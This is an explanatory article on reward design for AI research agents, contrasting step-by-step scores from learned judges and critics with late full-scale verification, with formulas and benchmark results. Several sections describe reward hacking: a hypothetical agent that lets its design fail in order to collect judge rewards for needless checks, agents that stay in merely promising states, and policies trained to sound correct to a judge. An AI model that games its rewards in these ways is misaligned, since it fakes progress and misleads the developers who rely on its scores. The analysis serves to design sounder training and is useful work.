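# Dense learned feedback and late external verification in open-ended research tasks

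## Two kinds of feedback on a research project

A research agent is a language model that uses software tools to plan, run and interpret investigations over many steps. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), applies the term only where the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The results of this training depend on how the score is assigned, and research is difficult to score.

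Developers can score a research project as it goes along or test its result at the end. To score it along the way, they have another model read what the agent did after every experiment and rate it, which takes seconds and costs little. To test it at the end, they check the final result with a full-scale experiment, a replication or a formal proof check, which may take days and usually happens once. Early scores can become less predictive of the final result as a project gets longer, or as training pushes the agent to raise the scores themselves. A late test gives little indication of which steps mattered, and it can also be wrong. Developers have to decide how much to rely on each kind of feedback.

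### A 48-hour project

Suppose an agent has 48 hours to improve the design of a neural network that classifies images. Training the network at full size costs too much to repeat, so the agent works on a miniature version. It runs 40 experiments of about an hour each. In each one, it changes the design, trains the miniature, checks the error rate and decides what to try next. After each experiment, a second language model, the judge, reads the code, the logs and the agent's notes and gives a score from 1 to 10. When the time is up, the agent submits one design. Engineers train it once at full size and measure its error on images not used during the project.

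Now suppose that experiment 7 introduces a change that helps the miniature but hurts the full-size network. The judge sees only the miniature's results and gives the experiment a 9, so the agent builds the next 33 experiments on top of it. The full-scale run then does badly, but it yields a single number, which doesn't show which experiment was responsible. This result is accurate, but it comes too late to correct the judge's misleading score before the agent chooses experiment 8.

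### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The project maps onto a handful of standard terms, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out from first principles. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the situation at hand. Here the policy is the agent's language model, and an action might be to double the width of the third layer and train again. An episode is one complete attempt, so the whole 48 hours make up a single episode. A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step. The return at a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, and Bista's formula lets later rewards count for less:

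Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives with the fortieth experiment has less than 2 per cent of its full weight when the agent chooses the first. The result of the full-scale run would then have almost no influence on the agent's early choices.

Two kinds of model can provide feedback before the final reward arrives. A critic, or value model, predicts the remaining return from the current state. After experiment 20, it would estimate how the full-scale run will turn out, given everything so far. A step judge, which much of the literature calls a process reward model, rates the step itself, for instance whether experiment 20 was a sensible test and whether the agent read the result correctly. Their outputs can differ for good reason. A clean experiment that shows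 the whole approach won't work should get a high rating from the step judge and lower the critic's prediction.

"Verifier" is a looser term than "external verification". Bista uses it for proof checkers, compilers and unit tests, but also for trained models that score an answer. External verification excludes those models because it covers only checks whose verdict comes neither from the policy nor from a model that predicts the verdict. The full-scale run therefore qualifies, but the judge doesn't, however good it is.

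Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one common way to turn rewards into changes in the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less resource-intensive variant of proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a critic about as large as the policy. GRPO needs no critic. The trainer runs the policy several times on the same task, scores every attempt, and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. The advantage is positive for attempts that scored above the average. Training then raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in the better attempts and lowers it in the worse ones, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. In Bista's example, four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1 have advantages of about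 0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. If these were four runs of the 48-hour project, all 40 experiments in the first run would get the same advantage of 0.9, including the ones that wasted an hour. If all four runs failed with the same score, every advantage would be zero and learning would stall. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes this weakness as its starting point.

### How often feedback comes, and what produces it

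Feedback has two properties that are easy to confuse but can vary independently, density and learnedness. Density is how often feedback comes. Dense feedback gives a score for every step, or for many, while final feedback is one score given after the agent submits its result. Learnedness is whether a trained model or a measurement produces the score. The 48-hour project can include all four combinations if a model also reviews the agent's write-up at the end.

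| | Learned (a trained model produces the score) | Measured (a test or calculation produces the score) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (at every step, or at many) | The judge's score after each small experiment | The miniature network's error rate after each small experiment |
| Final (once, after submission) | A reviewer model's grade for the submitted design and write-up | The full-size network's error rate in the single full-scale run |

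Dense learned feedback comes from a model that scores work in progress. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) derives a progress score from a language model and adds it to training as an intermediate reward. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a stronger "teacher" model grades every token that a smaller model writes. The lab compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won each game. Its method adds a coach who grades each move from "blunder" to "brilliant".

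But dense feedback can also come from measurement. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically, can accept or reject each step as the agent writes it, without relying on a model's judgment. *Tev* (2026) makes the same distinction in the literature on training agents, between learned or judged step rewards and "exact but proxy quantities", such as the fraction of software tests that pass or the similarity between the agent's code and a reference solution. In the 48-hour project, the miniature's error rate is measured exactly but is only a proxy for the error rate that matters, which is how experiment 7 could mislead an agent even without a judge.

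Final feedback often comes from a learned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the usual reward model for training chatbots predicts the probability that people would prefer a given text, and it typically gives one score to the whole reply. *DeepSeekMath* describes two versions of GRPO, one with a score for each answer and one with a score at the end of each reasoning step. A learned reward model supplies the scores in both, so the versions differ only in how dense the feedback is. The automated reviewers that some research agents use to grade a finished manuscript also provide learned feedback rather than external verification, even though they grade only at the end.

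Some papers also use "dense" for a graded score, however often it is given. *T1* (2026), on agents that work through a computer's command line, replaces an all-or-nothing reward with a count of the checks that an attempt satisfies, and calls the result dense. One of the rewards in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also gives credit for near misses. It depends on the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the model's output from a target sequence. Partial credit helps GRPO because attempts that all fail can still receive different scores, but it does not by itself identify the step that went wrong.

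### What makes research open-ended

A research task is open-ended, first of all, when nobody can write the answer key in advance. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of 15 open problems from 10 scientists, gives an agent a published paper and asks for a follow-up. Nobody has answered the question yet, so the benchmark grades with rubrics that scientists have verified instead of a reference answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) took its questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and had the original authors review what the agents wrote. Such expert reviews do not fit neatly into the table above, because they are external, in that no trained model produces the verdict, but are judgements rather than measurements.

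Research tasks can lack an answer key to different degrees. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) divides 100 research tasks into 30 with an explicit target, such as a metric that a computer can evaluate, and 70 that end in a qualitative finding, where nothing in the environment indicates whether the agent is getting closer. The 70 include all the tasks that ask for a mechanism, reconcile conflicting findings or overturn a consensus. The 48-hour project belongs with the 30 because it ends in an error rate. It is still open-ended in a weaker sense, because nobody knows the best design or how to find it, and the error rate leaves out much of what a researcher would want from two days' work, such as an explanation of why the new design is better.

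Failed experiments complicate the scoring further. Suppose the agent tries a popular technique in experiment 12 and finds no improvement. A reward for improvement would give the experiment no credit, even though the result may spare the agent ten variations on the same technique and, if written up, may spare other groups the same work. The experiment's value depends on what the agent would otherwise have tried, which cannot be measured from the experiment alone. A judge also cannot simply reward failures that look informative, because a bug in the code can produce the same flat result as a technique that does not work.

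Some of the value also appears only after the episode ends. A design may turn out to matter because it works on kinds of data that nobody had collected at the time, or because another group builds on the idea a year later. The full-scale run doesn't measure any of this, so although it provides the final feedback in the episode, it may be an early and rather poor estimate of what the research was worth.

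### Cost, delay, information and trust

A judge's score takes one call to a language model, while a full-scale training run can cost more than the 40 small experiments combined. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes delayed reward from slow or expensive verification. Delay, in the usual sense, is the number of steps between an action and its reward, and reinforcement-learning researchers have worked on it for a long time. Slow or expensive verification limits how much data anyone can collect, whatever the algorithm. The 48-hour project has both problems. Forty steps separate the first experiment from the final result, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts at each question, which here would mean 64 full-scale runs before GRPO could finish comparing attempts at a single task.

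The agent would also learn rather little from each of those runs. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord measures the information in bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the episode, and carries that much only when the agent succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, it carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, or about 0.47 bits at 10 per cent. Ord quotes Steve Newman on projects that last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." A graded result can carry more, in principle up to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

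Forty scores on a ten-point scale can carry at most about 133 bits, which explains much of the appeal of step judges. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, reports that across the field, signals about the outcome alone become uninformative as tasks take more steps, and developers create step-level signals to replace them. But a step judge's scores carry information about the judge's opinion, so if the judge favours tidy notes, much of the feedback will teach the agent to write tidy notes.

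Ding and colleagues base trust in a check on two properties, whether passing it guarantees that the claim is true and whether an agent can pass it without a true claim. They arrange checks on a ladder of eight rungs, with proof assistants at the top, executable tests just below, human experts on the sixth rung and a model's own judgement at the bottom. Bista's warning about step judges concerns the second property, because a judge that rewards plausible-looking steps can train a policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. It is much harder to pass a full-scale run just by sounding correct, although a single run's result can still be due to luck.

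Formal mathematics mostly avoids this trade-off. A proof assistant checks each step quickly and does not accept an invalid proof, so the agent gets feedback that is both frequent and trustworthy. The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Ding and colleagues find almost no other field with a checker of that quality. Neural-network design lacks one, so the agent in the 48-hour project has to choose its next experiment using a judge's opinion and a miniature's error rate.

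## Where step-by-step scores come from and how they are used

The judge in the 48-hour project is one of several ways to score unfinished work. Developers also train critics on past results, finish a piece of work several times from a given point and count the successes, or run a solver that can work out the right move. These methods differ in the resources they need, but the more important difference is what keeps their scores connected to the final result.

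| Source | What it reads | What it returns | What it costs | What ties it to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a rubric | The record of an attempt and a list of criteria | A grade for each step or stage | A model call per step or attempt | Only the quality of the criteria and of the judge |
| Trained step judge | The task, the work so far and a proposed step | The expected gain from the step | A set of labelled steps, then one model call per step | Labels from tasks with known answers |
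| Critic | The current state of the work | A forecast of the return | A second model and many finished episodes | The results of past episodes |
| Monte Carlo continuations | A point in the work | The share of continuations that succeed | Several complete finishes from every point | A final check on each continuation |
| Exact step check | The current state and an action | A verdict on the action | A run of a solver or checker | The correctness of the solver or checker |

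### A judge that grades each stage

In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write long research reports, which have no answer key. The agent works in four marked stages: it plans, searches, reviews its evidence and writes the answer. During training, it makes eight attempts at each question. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compares them and, for each stage, writes criteria that separate the stronger attempts from the weaker ones. It then reads each attempt in full and gives it 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion. A weighted average of these marks gives each stage a score between 0 and 1.

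A plan deserves some credit for the research it makes possible, so a stage's return is its own score plus the weighted scores of later stages. If every later stage has a weight of 1, a plan that scores 0.4 and leads to scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a return of 3.0. A plan that scores 0.8 but leads to scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 has a return of 2.2. Training then compares the returns of the same stage across the eight attempts, much as GRPO compares whole attempts.

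Each training step covers 32 questions. The judge makes 32 calls to write criteria and 256 to score the attempts, which takes only about five minutes in total. Li and colleagues also ran matched 600-step trainings from the same starting model. Training with stage scores produced a higher average across four benchmarks than training with a judge that scored only the final answer.

The stage scores are not based on any measurement, however. The judge reads the whole attempt, so it could be grading the plan by the quality of the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by hiding the answers of 265 attempts and scoring them again, and 89.9 per cent of the 2,045 marks for the earlier stages stayed the same. The judge is therefore fairly consistent, but a judge that consistently preferred the wrong kind of plan would also pass this test. According to one of the paper's theorems, stage scores bring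 the training update closer to the ideal one when the information that a final score leaves out outweighs the judge's accumulated error, and the test with hidden answers doesn't measure that error.

### Monte Carlo continuations, and a step judge that predicts them

A more direct way to score a half-finished piece of work is to finish it several times and see how often it succeeds. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, did this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. From a given point, they let a language model complete the search M times and calculated m, the share of completions that reached the known answer. The score of step t is the change in that share, multiplied by M/2 to give a convenient scale:

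gₜ = (mₜ − mₜ₋₁) × M/2

With eight continuations, the score runs from −4 to 4. If four of eight continuations succeed before a search and six succeed after it, the search's score is (0.75 − 0.5) × 4 = 1.

An estimate from such a small sample is noisy. Lee and colleagues drew smaller samples from a reference set of 32 continuations. The average error in m was 0.097 with four continuations and 0.037 with sixteen. The noise changed which of two steps looked better in 3.6 per cent of pairs with four continuations and 1.8 per cent with sixteen.

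More continuations reduce this noise, but they still measure how well a particular model can finish the work. A promising step scores badly if the model can't follow it up. The model also affects how many steps can receive a useful score. From the same 400 questions, a 32-billion-parameter model produced 240 usable pairs of steps and a 14-billion-parameter model produced 169. The weaker model produced fewer because it more quickly reached points from which its continuations all ended the same way.

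The method requires too many extra experiments for most research. In the 48-hour project, running eight continuations after each of the 40 experiments would require 6,240 more hours of small experiments and 320 full-scale runs. Lee and colleagues avoid running continuations during use by training a step judge to predict the score. The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, reads the question, a running summary of the search, the latest tool result and a proposed step. It then writes a short analysis and predicts the gain. Training used 2,294 pairs of steps and took 16 hours on eight graphics processors.

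The agent answered 47.2 per cent of questions correctly when the judge guiding it read the summary, but only 39.5 per cent when the judge read the full history instead. The scores have a real but indirect connection to the truth, because the judge imitates continuations that end in answers somebody already knew. Nobody can produce such labels for an open research question, so the judge has to apply what it learned from questions with an answer key.

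### Critics

A critic learns a similar forecast from episodes that the agent completes anyway, and adjusts it as more of each episode becomes known. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained search agents this way, using proximal policy optimization. The developer needs no extra continuations, but must train a second model on many finished episodes.

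In research, those episodes take a lot of time and compute. One completed 48-hour project gives the critic 40 intermediate states but only one full-scale result, so all 40 training examples share the same label, including any luck that affected the result. The examples also come from earlier versions of the policy, so the critic has to extrapolate when the agent tries something new.

A critic also predicts whatever reward the developers define. Xu and colleagues include scores from a step judge in the reward, so their critic learns to predict those scores as well as whether the answer is correct. The judge classified single steps as right or wrong with 61.3 per cent accuracy on a benchmark that the same researchers built, compared with 59.0 per cent for the model from which they trained it.

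### Exact step checks

For some tasks, a program can work out the best move, so no model needs to judge the step. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three puzzles that such programs can solve. An action earns +1 if it is among the solver's preferred moves, 0 if it is another legal move and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable. (In Sudoku, a wrong number also earns −1.) In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver finds every move that begins a shortest solution. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability that each cell hides a mine, and when no move is certain, it prefers the guess with the lowest risk. That guess earns +1 even if it hits a mine, because the score depends on the decision and not on its outcome.

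The trained model solved 80.6 per cent of Sudoku puzzles, against 29.0 per cent after GRPO training on final outcomes. The figures were 32.6 and 4.2 per cent in Minesweeper, and 28.4 and 12.2 per cent in Sokoban. A model trained with a third method, which estimated values from three Monte Carlo continuations at each state, solved no Sudoku puzzles. The untrained model had solved none either, so nearly all its continuations probably failed, leaving almost no successes to compare with failures. Yuan and colleagues did not match total computation across methods, so the exact margins are hard to interpret.

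They also tested the effect of unreliable checks. Swapping the rewards of +1 and 0 at random for 20 per cent of legal actions cut the Sokoban success rate from 28.4 to 14.6 per cent. With 40 per cent swapped, the success rate was 16.8 per cent, so the harm didn't grow steadily with the error rate. At both levels, the agent lost about half of what it had gained over the untrained model.

Few research tasks have a solver that can compute the best next experiment. Developers can check some smaller steps exactly, for example by rewarding each assertion that a piece of code passes, but passing does not show that the code was worth writing. For customer-service tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the solver with a stronger language model and rewarded actions that matched its choices. Success on held-out airline tasks rose from 26.1 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 under GRPO. Step scores produced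 this way again depend on the quality of a model's judgement.

### A score subtracted from the return

A score from any of these sources can enter the agent's training or its research in different places, and the same error does different harm in each. Its safest use is as a baseline, a number that the trainer subtracts from the return. Many training methods, including GRPO, build on an update of the form

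∇log π(a|s) × G

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change to the model's parameters that makes this action more likely. The return G determines how large the change is and whether it goes forwards or backwards. With a baseline b(s), the trainer uses G − b(s) instead of G. On average, the subtracted part adds up to nothing:

E[∇log π(a|s) b(s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)

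= b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The second line follows because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. The proof holds even if b(s) is inaccurate, as long as b(s) doesn't depend on the action.

A baseline changes how much the updates vary but not their average. Suppose an agent chooses between experiments A and B with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the choice, so that ∇log π is +½ for A and −½ for B. Experiment A gives a return of 11 and B a return of 10. Without a baseline, the update is 5.5 when the agent chooses A and −5 when it chooses B. The average is 0.25, a slight push towards A, but each update is about twenty times as large and half of them point the wrong way. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is 0.25 in both cases. With a baseline of 50, far above both returns, the updates are −19.5 and 20, which still average 0.25. If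 a bad critic supplies the baseline, the trainer needs many more episodes to average out the noise, but the agent still learns the same thing in the end.

GRPO's group average works in almost the same way. It includes the attempt's own score, which shrinks the average update by a factor of (n − 1)/n for n attempts but leaves its direction alone. (Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate operation, which changes how much each task counts.)

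This protection disappears when the critic's forecast replaces part of the return. Trainers often do this to avoid waiting for the end of an episode, or to reduce the noise from everything that happens later. Instead of G they use R + γV(s′), the reward for the step plus the discounted forecast V for the next state s′. If the forecast is off by e(s′), the average update is off by

γ E[∇log π(a|s) e(s′)]

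The action influences which state comes next, so the critic's error no longer cancels unless it is the same, on average, for every action.

Experiment 7 in the 48-hour project shows the difference. It helped the miniature but hurt the full-size network, so a critic that relies on the miniature's results will overrate the project from then on. If the inflated forecast serves as a baseline for the choice of experiment 8, it applies equally to every option and on average favours none of them. If it replaces the rest of the return, it credits experiment 7 with an improvement that the full-size network doesn't have.

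Generalized advantage estimation, which Xu and colleagues use, lets the trainer choose a point between these extremes with a parameter λ. At λ = 1, the trainer uses the full return, and the critic serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0, everything after the next step comes from the critic's forecast. A low λ is attractive for a long project because it removes so much noise, but it also makes training rely more on the critic and less on the full-scale run.

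### A score added to the reward

Adding step-by-step scores to the reward makes the agent maximize the sum of the final result and the scores. The best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for the final result.

Xu and colleagues found that simply combining step scores and outcomes made training unstable. They instead reward each intermediate step with the judge's score plus the outcome minus 1, where both the score and the outcome lie between 0 and 1. After a wrong answer, every step receives zero or less, so the agent can't gain reward from a failed search that looks good. After a correct answer, additional steps still increase the total reward. With no discounting, a search with two intermediate steps that score 0.8 each receives 2.6 in total, including 1 for the answer. A search with nine such steps receives 8.2 for the same answer, and only the step limit stops the agent from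 adding more.

Without such a safeguard, an agent may earn more reward by failing than by succeeding. In the last 20 hours of its project, an agent could finish a promising design and earn a final reward of 1, or it could spend each hour repeating an experiment it has already confirmed and receive 0.1 from the judge each time for careful checking. The 20 repeats earn 2, so an agent that maximizes total reward will let the design fail.

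Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add intermediate rewards without this effect in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The developer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and has to pay when it moves back. Along an episode of n steps, with discounting, every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

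[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), since every attempt starts from the same state. The last term is harmless only if the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, including when time runs out. The final step then subtracts the potential of the state before it, and the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) in every episode.

The table shows the calculation for the last 20 hours, with γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0. Φ has the same error as the judge and rises by 0.1 with every needless check. Work on the design raises it to 0.5.

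| | Finish the design | Run 20 needless checks |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per check | 0 | 2 |
| **Total with the bonus** | **1** | **2** |
| Shaping terms before the end | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shaping term at the end | −0.5 | −2 |
| **Total with shaping** | **1** | **0** |

If the developer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end, the totals with shaping are 1.5 and 2, and the needless checks again produce the higher total.

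Shaping and baselines are closely related. From any step t onwards, the remaining shaping terms add up to −Φ(sₜ), so the shaped return is the ordinary return minus a baseline, Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). This is why Φ can be a learned critic, even a poor one, without changing which policy is best, though a poor one can slow learning considerably. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only when returns are complete, so a trainer who cuts episodes short or fills in the rest with forecasts loses that guarantee.

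Yuan and colleagues use rewards that don't have this form, and they don't claim that the best policy stays the same in general. In Sokoban, an agent could repeatedly step away from the shortest path and back again, earning +1 on each return. They avoid this problem by setting γ to 0, so that each action counts only for its own reward and the agent gains nothing by taking a detour to earn a later one. The agent learns to agree with the solver, which works as long as the solver is right.

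The labels of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, cancel. Each one is a change in the success rate, so over an episode they add up to the final outcome minus the initial success rate, apart from the scaling factor. The predictions of the step judge trained on these labels may not cancel, because it estimates each gain separately. If it rates a repeated search at +0.1 every time, twenty repetitions add up to 2, just like the needless checks. To make sure the predictions cancel, a developer would have to score the states with one function and take the differences. Lee and colleagues have not used their judge as a training reward and leave that to future work.

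### Reward and value

The needless checks can arise even when the judge's estimates are accurate. A state's reward is what the state is worth in itself, while its value also includes what it is likely to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that mixing even a small amount of value into the reward can produce the worst possible behaviour.

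Their example has three states. In the first, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε, so it usually stays there a long time. It then reaches a stepping stone, where every step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on gets an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

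The stepping stone has a high value because the goal is one move away. A designer might therefore give it a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that stays there then appears to receive 5 per step, whereas one that moves on appears to receive only about 1.03, because it spends most of its time waiting at the start. An agent that maximizes this reward stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible for any policy.

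Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for these three states. They define the faulty reward as a mixture, (1 − β)r + βV, of the true reward r and the value V, up to scale and a constant. For any fixed share β, however small, the best policy for the mixture earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. A better critic wouldn't help, because the value function here is already exact. Using the value as a potential would help, because an agent that stays in place then gains nothing from the shaping terms.

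Learned rewards can unintentionally include value. In a common method, people compare short pieces of behaviour and a model infers a reward from their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each piece, but they also prefer pieces that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method recovers the value function plus a constant. A step judge trained on researchers' preferences between unfinished projects could learn value in the same way, because a researcher who likes a step usually likes where it seems to lead.

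The behaviour has appeared at least in games and simulations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In an older experiment, researchers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride around the destination without arriving.

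According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can easily stay in merely promising ones. Research often fits this description, because a finished result ends a line of work, while an agent can stay close to a result until the budget runs out. However, their proof covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of the mixture to be too strict for real settings.

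One might instead reward each action's advantage, or how much worse it is than the best available action. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others (2024), who note that rewarding the exact advantage leaves the best policies unchanged. When the learned reward only approximated the advantage, their agents performed poorly in a set of test environments.

### A score that selects

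Step scores can also be used to choose an agent's next step without being used in training. Lee and colleagues had an agent propose four possible next steps, scored them with the step judge and carried out the one with the highest score. This raised average accuracy over three sets of search questions from 29.5 to 38.8 per cent for one agent and from 62.9 to 66.8 per cent for a specialized research agent. Because the agents were not trained on the scores, they did not learn to seek high scores from the judge, and a developer who finds a fault in the judge can replace it without retraining them.

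Selecting the highest-scoring step can also introduce error, because the judge tends to have overrated that step. If all the candidates are equally good and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score is too high by an average of about 1.0 standard deviation with four candidates, 1.4 with eight and 1.8 with sixteen. Choosing between equally good steps does no harm in itself, but if the judge regularly overrates some kinds of bad step, a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one.

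Lee and colleagues saw signs of this on the middle level of GAIA, a test for general assistants. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points with two candidates, 3.8 with four and 8.9 with eight, then fell with sixteen. They attribute the fall to steps that seemed informative being chosen over candidates that would have given the correct answer, so the agent kept searching until it ran out of steps.

The final result does little to correct such a mistake, because a good step that the judge rejects produces no result at all. An overrated step that the agent carries out may at least end in a poor result. The same applies to a critic that screens whole research ideas. During training, selection also determines what the agent can learn from. Yuan and colleagues sample four actions at every state and continue from one with the highest reward, which steers the agent towards states that the solver favours and away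 from those the agent would reach on its own.

One of the hardest GAIA questions shows how a selector can discard a correct result. The agent guessed the right answer, "mice", but had found no text that confirmed it. The judge gave the answer a low score and the agent kept searching, although the answer would have passed the final check.

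## Why learned scores become less accurate over a long project

A learned score that works well on short tasks can become a less accurate guide to the final result over a long project, for four reasons. The judge has more to read. The agent changes, and its work no longer resembles the work on which developers tested the judge. Picking the highest-scoring option out of many favours options that the judge overrates. And training can reward the agent for raising the score whether or not the research improves. These effects often occur together, but they need different remedies. A summary might help a judge that makes mistakes on long records, but it won't stop an agent from learning to raise the score without improving the research.

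### Longer records

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. It used 1,000 attempts by five agents at tasks such as web research and customer service. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). Steps that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. Two experts labelled each attempt separately and agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps. Twenty language models then read the complete attempts and labelled the same steps.

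The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in reasoning mode, matched the experts on 81.6 per cent of steps. It found the first harmful step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8 per cent of attempts. In the longest quarter of attempts, the judges' accuracy on single steps was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower. Their accuracy on the first harmful step fell more, by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

Part of that larger fall occurs because a judge has more chances to make a mistake in a longer record. To find a first error at step k, it has to pass every earlier step and then recognize the error. If the judge gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.95, this is 77 per cent for an error at step 5, 60 per cent at step 10 and 13 per cent at step 40. Real judges' mistakes aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a judge can become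 worse at locating errors in long records even if it reads each step as well as before.

Errors also build up when developers add the step scores together. Random errors partly cancel, but bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 and is also 0.1 too high on average. Over 10 steps, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a bias of 1. Over 160 steps, these grow to about 6.3 and 16. The bias doesn't affect comparisons between attempts of the same length, but it favours the longer attempt when the lengths differ.

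The judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely gave the positive label too often. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they frequently marked as helpful. Research contains many exploratory steps, and their usefulness often becomes clear only later, when the agent does or doesn't use what it found.

Even perfect step labels would predict the result less well in a long attempt, because one mistake can spoil a lot of good work. In failed attempts at one set of tasks requiring several rounds of software calls, experts still labelled 64.3 per cent of the steps as helpful. The agent with the lowest success rate had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make further mistakes.

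The attempts in this benchmark are short compared with the 40 experiments of the 48-hour project, with average lengths of 2.7 to 15.8 steps across the groups of successful and failed attempts. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included some longer ones, with up to 64 turns. Judges compared two complete records of the same task and chose the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. General-purpose language models chose correctly in 60.2 per cent of pairs with at most 5 turns, 71.8 per cent with 16 to 20 turns and 65.8 per cent with more than 30. For reward models that output a single number, the figures were 56.8, 64.8 and 52.0 per cent.

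The language models therefore did better on the longest records than on the shortest, but worse than on those in the middle. However, many of the shortest records come from tasks where none of the available tools are useful and the agent should notice this, and judges find those tasks hard for reasons other than length. Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than chance. This finding probably rests on few pairs, because the average record has fewer than 7,000 tokens in every group of tasks and the longest record has just under 30,000.

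Judges also handled faults differently depending on where they occurred. In tasks that included dangerous requests, they often failed to penalize a violation at the end if many helpful turns came before it. Wang and colleagues noticed this pattern while reading individual cases and did not measure how common it was. Only 51 of their 1,171 pairs concern refusals. In other tasks, a user changed the request halfway through, and weaker judges preferred the agent that completed the original plan. A research judge could similarly prefer an agent that keeps to its original plan after an early experiment shows that the research question is the wrong one.

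*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer material. Each of its 2,400 pairs shows two records of the notes a language model kept while working through a long text, conversation or piece of writing. The table gives, for four of the judges, the percentage of pairs in which each chose the better record.

| Judge | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
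|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 28.8 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |

Eleven of the twelve judges that Tang and colleagues break down by length were less accurate at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. But Qwen2.5-7B improved, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were most accurate at lengths in between, so their claim that performance "invariably declines" as records get longer overstates the results. Scores can fall below 50 per cent because answers that the grading program couldn't read counted as wrong, so Llama's steep decline may partly reflect unreadable answers rather than wrong ones. The mix of tasks also differs between lengths.

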